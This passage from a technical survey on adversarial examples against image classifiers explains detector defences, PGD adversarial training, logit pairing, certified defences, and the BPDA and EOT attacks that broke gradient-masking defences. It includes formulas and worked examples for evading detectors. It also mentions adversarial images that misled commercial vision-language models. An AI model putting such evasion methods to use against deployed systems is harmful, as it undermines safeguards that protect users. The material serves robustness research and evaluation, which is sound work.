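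| Dropout uncertainty | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 to 3.68; CIFAR-10: about fivefold, to 1.1 |
| Blurring | Removed 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase |

Dropout raised the required distance most. Carlini and Wagner call its 3.68 on MNIST the largest distance for any of the defences, although they report 3.81 for kernel density on the same dataset. Kernel density was useless on CIFAR-10, however, where 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. A person can begin to notice the change to a digit at a distance of 3.7 or 3.8. Dropout's distance of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 amounts to about 5 steps on the 0–255 scale if the attack spreads the change evenly over the image, and Carlini and Wagner could not see it.

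Carlini and Wagner described dropout as the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken. An attacker who cannot predict which units dropout will turn off has to fool many networks at once, which is almost as hard as making an example that transfers to an unknown network.

Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. To simulate the third attacker, who doesn't know those parameters, Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of a defence on separate halves of the data, then made adversarial examples on one copy and tested them on the other. For the extra-class detector, 98% of the examples transferred at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 98% at 5.1 without any detector. For the dropout detector, 90% transferred, and 98% did when the distance was increased by 15%.

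### MagNet

A detector that learns from adversarial examples may recognise only the attacks it has met. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained on ordinary images alone. Their defence uses autoencoders, networks that compress or otherwise simplify an image and then try to reproduce it. An autoencoder trained on digits should reproduce a digit well and anything else badly. MagNet uses this in three ways:

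- A first detector rejects images with a large difference between input and reconstruction.
- A second detector compares the classifier's probabilities for the image with those for its reconstruction, and rejects the image if they diverge.
- A "reformer" passes each remaining image through an autoencoder, and the classifier labels the result.

MagNet's detectors tend to catch high-confidence adversarial examples, which involve larger changes, while its reformer tends to remove the small changes in low-confidence ones. Against ten attacks by someone who didn't know about the defence, MagNet either rejected or correctly labelled at least 92% of adversarial images on MNIST and at least 76% on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

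Meng and Chen conceded that a fully informed attacker could defeat MagNet, and their own test against the reformer confirmed it. They argued for security through variety, by analogy with cryptographic keys. They trained eight autoencoders, penalising them for resembling one another, and picked one at random for each test. Examples made for one autoencoder almost always failed on the other seven, where accuracy was above 90%, and the random choice gave about 81%. This is roughly what a seven-in-eight chance of picking an untargeted autoencoder would give, since seven-eighths of 92.5% is 80.9%, and nobody had yet tried to fool all eight at once.

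Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did the equivalent six months later without access to the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and solved

minimise ‖δ‖² + c Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x + δ) + d Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x + δ) − τⱼ, 0 )

The term ℓⱼ is the logit margin after the image has passed through the jth reformer, with κ = 1 to help transfer. Dⱼ is the jth detector's score and τⱼ its threshold. The attack searches for c and d together. As a safety margin, the attackers set stricter thresholds than the real defence, rejecting 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%.

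The resulting images got past the real defence and were classified as a randomly chosen target label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar defence that cleans each image with a generative network. Here they had full access and ran their usual attack through the cleaning network. The network amplified the perturbation, leaving the "cleaned" images about 35% further from the originals than the adversarial images were.

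MagNet was weaker against attackers who didn't know about it than its tests suggested. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that EAD, an attack that also penalises the L1 norm, got past MagNet without using any knowledge of it.

### When two gradients conflict

Detectors kept appearing, including one based on local intrinsic dimensionality, and their inventors increasingly tested them with a combined loss. Many of these tests failed to break the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, argued that the combined loss was often at fault. In its usual form the attacker minimises

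L(x′, t) + λ g(x′)

within a fixed budget, where L is the classifier's loss for the target label t and g is the detector's score, which has to fall below zero. The result depends on the weight λ. If λ is too large, the attack pushes the detector's score far below zero while the classifier still gives the correct label. If it is too small, the reverse happens. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because part of the budget goes on a condition that the image already meets.

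An example with two pixel values shows why a better λ may not exist. Let the gradient of L be a = (1, 0) and the gradient of g be b = (−0.8, 0.6), which point in largely opposite directions. A small step against a + λb lowers L only if λ is below 1.25, and lowers g only if λ is above 0.8. Suppose that further along the attack's path b has grown to (−8, 6) while a is unchanged. Then λ must be between 0.08 and 0.125, so no fixed λ lowers both L and g at both points.

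At each step, Selective PGD follows the gradient of either the classifier's loss L or g, rather than the gradient of their sum. It uses L if the classifier does not yet output the target label t, and g if it does.

When the gradients oppose each other, though, each kind of step can undo the last. In the example, a step against a lowers L by 1 unit and raises g by 0.8. Orthogonal PGD therefore removes from the chosen gradient the part that lies along the other one:

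a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b if the label is not yet t

b − (a·b / ‖a‖²) a if it is

With these numbers, the first formula gives (0.36, 0.48). A step against this vector lowers L by 0.36 units and, to a first approximation, leaves g unchanged. The attack progresses more slowly this way, but its progress lasts. If the two gradients were exactly opposed, the subtraction would leave nothing and the attack would stall.

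Bryniarski and colleagues tried both methods on four detectors that nobody had broken. The honeypot defence trains hidden patterns into the classifier as bait, and flags images that activate the network as the bait does. Dense Layer Analysis applies a second network to the classifier's activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second classifier that works on a transformed version of the image. The fourth detector uses a method from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages, and collects statistics on the differences between neighbouring pixels.

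The table gives the share of targeted attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector at an L-infinity budget of 0.01, with the detector set to flag 5% of ordinary images.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective PGD | Orthogonal PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (CIFAR-10) | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis (CIFAR-10) | at most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency (CIFAR-10) | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
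| Steganalysis (ImageNet) | 3% | — | 98.8% |

At a budget of 0.031, close to the common 8/255, every success rate was at least 99.6%. At the smaller budget, removing the shared component reduced Orthogonal PGD's success rate against Dense Layer Analysis by more than half, so neither method is always better. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct than the others. That detector counts rounded pixel differences, which have no usable gradient, so Bryniarski and colleagues substituted a smooth approximation. They also replaced the original final classifier with a small neural network. They warned against applying their attack to new detectors without adapting it.

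### Is detection easier than classification?

The turn to detection rested on the belief that it is the easier task. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is at most a factor of two in the budget, if computation is free. Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε, which means that it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of it. From this detector one can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

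1. If the detector accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search for any accepted image within ε/2 and output the label of that one.

An attacker who moves an image by at most ε/2 cannot defeat this classifier. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the original is one and lies within ε/2 of the altered image. Any image the search returns is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector labels it correctly.

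The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether claims are plausible, not as a practical defence. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known classifier without extra data reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 made claims that implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. Unlimited computation might make such classifiers possible, but Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to use computation to gain this much robustness. He also argues that the limit appears to be a lack of data, and the construction needs no extra data. Both arguments are judgements about current knowledge, not part of the proof.

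Researchers have continued to work on detectors, paying more attention to informed attackers. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies adversarial training to the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers detectors from one network to another, and its final test uses attacks that target both the classifier and the detector. *USAD* (2026), a statistical test on sets of images, also includes such an attack, but the attack's objective subtracts the detection statistic from the classifier's loss with no adjustable weight. Bryniarski and colleagues found this kind of sum unreliable, so a good result against the attack is weak evidence of robustness.

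Other recent detectors protect vision-language models, which take both images and text. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on PGD examples and found that it also separated ordinary images from those made by four other attacks. Such generalisation is useful against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but it does not predict much about how the detector would perform against one who does. In 2017 the extra-class detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits from an unaware attacker and none from an informed one.

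Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network, the verifier, on adversarial examples made to fool both it and the classifier. The system rejects an image when the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. In effect, the verifier is an adversarially trained classifier. Like other such classifiers, it is less accurate on ordinary images (85.7% compared with 93.0% on CIFAR-10).

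The verifier did much better under direct attack than detectors based on confidence or on the classifier's activations. But with about 5% false positives, it still missed 57% of the PGD examples that fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and 96% of those from a Carlini-Wagner-style attack with an L2 limit of 3.0. The verifier had trained only on L-infinity attacks, but the L2 limit was also looser, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays well within it. On STL-10, whose images are larger, an L2 norm of 3.0 is a smaller change per pixel, and the verifier missed 38% of the L2 examples and 51% of the PGD examples.

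## Training on multi-step examples, the defence that held

In June 2017, while other groups were still proposing detectors, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues returned to adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained on multi-step examples, which Kurakin and colleagues had tried on ImageNet without benefit. Researchers later broke nearly every other defence of the period, but nine years of attacks have lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network by less than two points.

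### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues started from the objective that Tramèr and colleagues had used to explain why single-step training fails. The objective is to choose the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss within the budget. The attacker's fixed-budget problem is to find the worst case by maximising the loss, and training then minimises that maximum over the weights.

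A low value of this objective would rule out every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented. If the worst-case loss on an image is below 0.69, no permitted change can alter the label the classifier gives it. In practice, the worst case has to be approximated with an attack, so the strength of the defence depends on how close that attack comes to the true maximum.

Lowering the worst-case loss by gradient descent requires its gradient with respect to the weights. By Danskin's theorem, for smooth functions this equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case image. Each training step can therefore generate adversarial images and update the weights on them as if they were ordinary images. The theorem does not strictly apply, because ReLU units are not smooth and the attack finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial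 loss fell steadily during training.

### Projected gradient descent

For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD):

x₀ = x + u, where u is random and within the budget

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves the image to the nearest point within the budget. Under an L-infinity budget, it clips each pixel value separately, as BIM does. Under an L2 budget, it scales down the whole perturbation, so one of length 0.75 shrinks by a third to meet a budget of 0.5.

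Suppose an image has two pixel values, which change by a and b on the 0–255 scale. The budget is 8 and the step size is 4. If the loss changes by a × b, its gradient is (b, a).

1. The random start is (5, 1), where the gradient is (1, 5). Both signs are positive, so the step leads to (9, 5). The first value is over budget, and the projection moves the image to (8, 5).
2. The gradient is now (5, 8). The step leads to (12, 9), and the projection returns the image to (8, 8).

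The loss has risen from 5 to 64, the highest value the budget allows. BIM differs from PGD only in starting at the original image. In this example the gradient there is (0, 0), so BIM would never move. From a random start at (−5, −1), PGD would reach (−8, −8), a different maximum with the same loss.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. They found that robustness requires a large network. Very small networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size could learn to classify unaltered images. For CIFAR-10 they made a standard residual network ten times wider.

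The MNIST network correctly labelled 98.8% of unaltered digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest attack, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. FGSM reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design to 6.4%. The CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the 7-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step version.

### Is PGD the strongest attack of its kind?

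These figures mean little if PGD often stops at a poor local maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each of several images from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the final loss values for each image were close together, with no outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

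They conjectured that no attack using only first derivatives would find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but expected them to be hard to find.

The group also released an MNIST network and invited attacks on it in *mnist challenge* (2017), a public contest that accepted entries until 2022. The table gives the network's accuracy under some of the white-box attacks, with a budget of 0.3.

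| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Restarts alone lowered the model's accuracy by almost three percentage points, and four years of new methods lowered it by only 1.6 more. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than PGD with 50 restarts, so PGD had missed some adversarial examples that a gradient-free search could find.

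MultiTargeted relies only on first derivatives. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues introduced it in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) and explained why ordinary PGD can fail even on a linear classifier. Suppose there are three classes and one input value, which the attacker can change by any δ between −1 and 1. The logit of the first wrong class minus that of the true class is −1 + 0.8δ, and for the second wrong class the difference is −1 − 1.2δ. An untargeted attack raises whichever difference is larger. From any start above zero it moves to δ = 1, where the larger difference is −0.2 and the label is still correct. From any start below zero it moves to δ = −1, where the larger difference is 0.2 and the attack succeeds. An attack with two random starts therefore succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted runs PGD once for each wrong class and always succeeds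 here. Gowal and colleagues proved that it finds the optimal perturbation for any linear classifier, given at least one run per wrong class and a convex set of permitted changes.

This disproves the strict claim that PGD is the strongest first-order attack. The looser conjecture holds up better for Mądry's own networks. MultiTargeted lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.03%, and ordinary PGD with a well-chosen optimiser, loss and step size lowered the MNIST network's to 88.21%, slightly below MultiTargeted's result. Gowal and colleagues found that PGD's usual settings, sign steps of constant size on the cross-entropy loss, were suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year.

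Other networks show larger gaps. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) presents a version of PGD that switches between losses during a run. It reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained by Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fast method to 44.5%, compared with 46.6% for the best single loss. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) corrected PGD's step size and loss and combined the result with two other attacks as AutoAttack. They tested more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, often by more than 10%.

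Plain PGD still works against systems with no special defence. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran it on public image encoders, and the resulting images misled current commercial vision-language models.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, lists Mądry's CIFAR-10 network at 44.04% robust accuracy for perturbations of up to 8/255. In April 2026 the best entry had 73.71%. The leaderboard's entries differ in several respects at once, so they give only a rough idea of where the gain came from. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a standard network.

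| Network | Added synthetic images | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-34-10, best later method | None | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Better training methods raised robust accuracy by 14 points without extra data or a larger network. Much of the remaining gain came from synthetic images made by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The shallower network, trained with 20 million of these images, scores almost 10 points higher than the best WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images.

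Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading network. They still used 10-step PGD, with a loss that balances accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. To decide how to spend their computing budget, they first trained many smaller networks and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The fit indicated that earlier groups had used networks too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights then beat the previous 267-million-weight leader by about a point, with the same amount of training computation.

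As N and D grow, the loss approaches E, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. They also suspected that some attacked images no longer showed the labelled object, so three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the network had misclassified. Average human accuracy was 90.5%, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. The team judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid, and without these the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%.

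The two 90% figures match, but the human figure comes from three people who knew the project. They also misread more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the perturbation does not explain all of their errors.

MeanSparse, an operator added to Bartoldson's network after training, gives 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names the resulting model the most robust. RobustBench ranks it second because PGD variants using BPDA, which replaces a step that has no useful gradient, lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the network without the operator.

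### Adversarial logit pairing

In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow applied PGD training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They chose Mądry's method because it had survived a re-evaluation of nine defences earlier that year. Training took about six days on 53 graphics cards, and the network correctly labelled only 3.9% of images under targeted white-box attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They credited Mądry's success on smaller datasets to PGD's random start, but their own attack also had one, so a random start was not sufficient for ImageNet at this perturbation limit.

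Their new defence, adversarial logit pairing, added a penalty to the training loss:

λ × (squared distance between the logits for an image and those for its adversarial version)

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the two images the same label. The penalty also pushes the network to give them similar scores for every class. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 27.9%.

The attacks behind this figure ran for at most 10 steps of up to 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel value by at most 20/255. Because the permitted range is 32/255 wide, an attack whose random start fell near one end could not reach the other.

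Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the network that Kannan's team had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Raising the number of PGD steps from the released code's default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy sharply. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan's team accepted the result but replied that the figures in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released.

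Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images. Around some images, the defended network's loss was lower and bumpier than an undefended network's. PGD needed more steps to increase the loss there, but it still succeeded, and at a perturbation size of 16/255 both networks had roughly zero accuracy.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, extended the test to other datasets and to logit squeezing, a method from Kannan's paper that penalises large logits and needs less compute. They compared PGD at its default settings with a version that took larger steps and ran for 200 or 400 iterations, and repeated the longer attack from many random starts (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets). The perturbation budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. "PGD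 training" here means training only on adversarial examples.

| Dataset and defence | Default PGD | Longer PGD | Longer PGD, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
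| Tiny ImageNet, PGD training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

Stopping an attack too early reversed the ranking of defences on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, as well as overstating each one's accuracy, because the short attack was worst at finding adversarial examples in the networks with the most distorted loss. A researcher who compares defences under 10 steps of PGD may therefore be favouring those that distort the loss. A simple precaution is to keep adding steps and restarts until the measured accuracy stops falling.

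The MNIST results also limit what can be concluded from Mądry's 100,000 restarts. On a network trained with clean logit pairing, a variant that pairs unrelated images, Mosbach and colleagues found digits for which only a few of 10,000 starting points led PGD to a high loss. Restarts therefore agree closely only on some networks, and evaluators have to check for this on each one.

On MNIST, adversarial logit pairing combined with PGD training kept up to 89.9% accuracy under the longest attack, slightly more than PGD training alone. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from real robustness or from a remaining distortion of the loss.

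Adversarial training later worked on ImageNet at smaller perturbation budgets. Bunzel counts 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench, which average 46.7% robust accuracy at 4/255, a quarter of the budget in Kannan's experiments.

### Cost, accuracy and other norms

Every attack step during training needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a 10-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation.

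PGD training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry's CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with PGD training. Bunzel compared the networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Many of the CIFAR comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. For the ten CIFAR-100 networks with an exact match, the average loss is 14.0 points.

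The protection is also largely specific to the norm used in training. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained on L-infinity perturbations, was still quite accurate against L2 perturbations of size 4.5, which are large enough that they can confuse a person. But *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* found the network highly vulnerable to L2 perturbations, and less robust to L0 perturbations than undefended networks. Mądry and colleagues had tested it with PGD, and evidently overestimated its L2 robustness as a result.

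The same paper found that the network did little better than a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so a change of at most 0.3 leaves nearly all of them on the same side of the threshold, and thresholding removes the change. Thresholding doesn't stop an attacker with an L0 budget, who can turn a few pixels from black to white. The high MNIST figures may therefore be due more to the dataset than to the training method.

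MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack, including colour changes and small distortions of shape, at 20 strengths. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that the worst-case robustness of the 16 networks in the benchmark's original study was below random guessing.

### Certified defences

PGD training has held for nine years, but there is no proof that it will continue to. A certified defence can prove, for an individual image, that no permitted perturbation will change the label. One approach calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take under any permitted perturbation. The label is guaranteed if the lowest possible logit for the true class is above the highest possible logit for every other class. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so this test usually fails unless the network was trained to keep them narrow. Mosbach and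 colleagues noted in 2018 that useful guarantees required such training, and that the methods did not yet scale to ImageNet.

Verifiable robustness can come with low accuracy on unaltered images, as RobustBench's entry for one CIFAR-10 network shows. The network has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.4 points. Few networks have such a precise figure. But this one labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, barely more than Mądry's network does under attack.

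Randomised smoothing, which takes the most common label among many noisy copies of an image, works with networks of any size because it treats them as black boxes. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies get the same label. If the decision boundary were flat and at distance r from the image, p would be Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A flat boundary turns out to be the worst case, so for any network the smoothed label cannot change within an L2 distance of

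r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, r is 0.32. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a high probability that the defender chooses.

These distances are small in L-infinity terms. If an attacker spreads an L2 change of 0.32 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value moves by about 1.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. To cover changes of up to 8 steps in every value, the L2 radius must be 1.74. Even if 99% of the noisy copies agreed, reaching that radius would require a σ of about 0.75, three-quarters of the range from black to white.

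## Defences that hide or randomise the gradient

PGD training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. During 2017 several groups proposed defences that needed less computation. Most of these kept an ordinary classifier and either processed each image before classifying it or added random choices to the network. The groups often tested their defences with iterative attacks, which failed. But PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack follow the network's gradient, so they fail against a fragile classifier with a useless gradient as well as against a robust one.

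The machine-learning conference ICLR announced its accepted papers in January 2018. WIRED reported that March that Anish Athalye had put up a web page three days after the announcement, claiming to have broken seven of the papers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the attacks in February in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which won a best paper award at ICML. They counted 13 accepted papers on defences, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of those nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

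### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

Single-step adversarial training had shown that a network can learn to mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way someone designed a defence. They found three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The usual cause is a step with no derivative, such as rounding, but numerical instability can have the same effect.
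- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices. An attacker who uses the gradient from one run is attacking a network that will probably never occur again.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a long loop, in which each round works on the output of the last. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds. If each is 0.9, the product after 200 rounds is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and if each is 1.1, it is about 2 × 10⁸.

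They also listed five signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time, although it could replace the whole image with one from another class.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
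- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

In the first three cases, an attacker with more steps, more knowledge or more freedom does worse than expected, which suggests a fault in the attack. A defence that shows none of these signs may still mask its gradients, since Athalye and colleagues say that the list may not cover every kind of masking. Several of the ICLR papers reported results that showed one of the signs.

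### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence in the forward pass, which computes the loss. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it replaces any step that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation.

The simplest case is a defence that cleans an image with some function g and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The cleaned image should look much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the derivative of g as that of the identity function, which is 1:

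∇ₓL(g(x), y) ≈ ∇ᵥL(v, y), evaluated at v = g(x)

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned one. Bengio and colleagues proposed the same substitution in 2013 and called it the "straight-through estimator".

A quantiser can hide the gradient by rounding pixel values to a few levels. Suppose the levels are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the classifier changes its label when one pixel's value rises above 0.605. The pixel's original value is 0.60, which the quantiser rounds to 0.5. Any change that keeps the value between 0.375 and 0.625 has no effect, so the true gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress.

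With BPDA, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the quantised value, 0.5. If the gradient is positive, the attack raises the input by 0.01, from 0.60 to 0.61. The quantiser still returns 0.5, and two more steps raise the input to 0.62 and then 0.63. The quantiser rounds 0.63 to 0.75, which is above 0.605, so the label changes. The attack moved the input by 0.03, just within a budget of 8/255, and the quantiser enlarged that change to 0.25.

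Using the smooth function in both directions can weaken the attack, because it amounts to attacking a network without the quantiser. In the example, a minimum-distance attack would stop at 0.61, where the undefended classifier is already wrong, but the real defence would round 0.61 back to 0.5 and restore the correct label. BPDA avoids this because it runs the real defence on each altered image in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the defence in both directions was completely ineffective against one ICLR defence, PixelDefend, and many times less effective than BPDA against another, thermometer encoding.

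BPDA's gradient is only approximate, and it usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, started from Goodfellow's theory that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the markings on a thermometer. With l levels, the kth entry is

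τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. A small change to the pixel value either leaves this string unchanged or switches an entry between 0 and 1.

Ordinary PGD cannot follow a gradient through this discrete encoding, so Buckman and colleagues wrote their own attack, which searches over the encoded values. They also used it for adversarial training, with seven steps per image. They reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, compared with 50.00% for the best earlier method. If correct, this would have been a large improvement over PGD training.

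However, Athalye and colleagues found one of the warning signs in the original results. Black-box adversarial examples, made for an ordinary PGD-trained network, had reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, with full access to the network, had only reduced it to about 80%.

For BPDA, they used this smooth version of the code:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For 0.66 the entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up to a whole number gives back the real code. (The paper says to round down, which would turn all ten entries into zeros.) The first six entries have a slope of 1 and the rest a slope of 0, so the estimated gradient for the pixel is the sum of the network's gradients at the first six entries.

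This example also shows why an attack should use the stand-in only in the backward pass. The network was trained on ones and zeros, never on entries such as 0.26, so its output on a smooth code is a poor predictor of its output on a real one.

The stand-in is crude because it leaves out the seventh entry, which is the next to switch on as the value rises, but it was accurate enough for BPDA to work. On a network with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training, Buckman's attack had left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and to 0% at the full budget.

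With adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. PGD training without the encoding gave 47% in the same study, so the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training with an attack too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

### EOT: averaging over random choices

A random defence presents a different problem. The attacker cannot know the next random choice, so the perturbation has to work for most of them. Expectation over transformation (EOT) maximises the average loss. If the defence applies transformation t with probability p(t), the average is

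E[L(t(x), y)] = Σₜ p(t) L(t(x), y)

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the probabilities do not depend on x, so

∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] = Σₜ p(t) ∇ₓL(t(x), y) = E[∇ₓL(t(x), y)]

The gradient of the average loss is therefore the average of the gradients. The attacker can estimate it by drawing k transformations at random, computing the gradient through each, and taking the mean.

The number of draws the attacker needs depends on how much the gradients vary, not on how many transformations exist. If a pixel's gradient is normally distributed with a standard deviation five times its mean, a single draw has the right sign 58% of the time, the mean of ten draws 74%, and the mean of forty draws 90%. Even the noisier estimates are useful, because the attacker makes new draws at every step and the errors partly cancel over hundreds of steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used ten draws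 per step against one of the ICLR defences.

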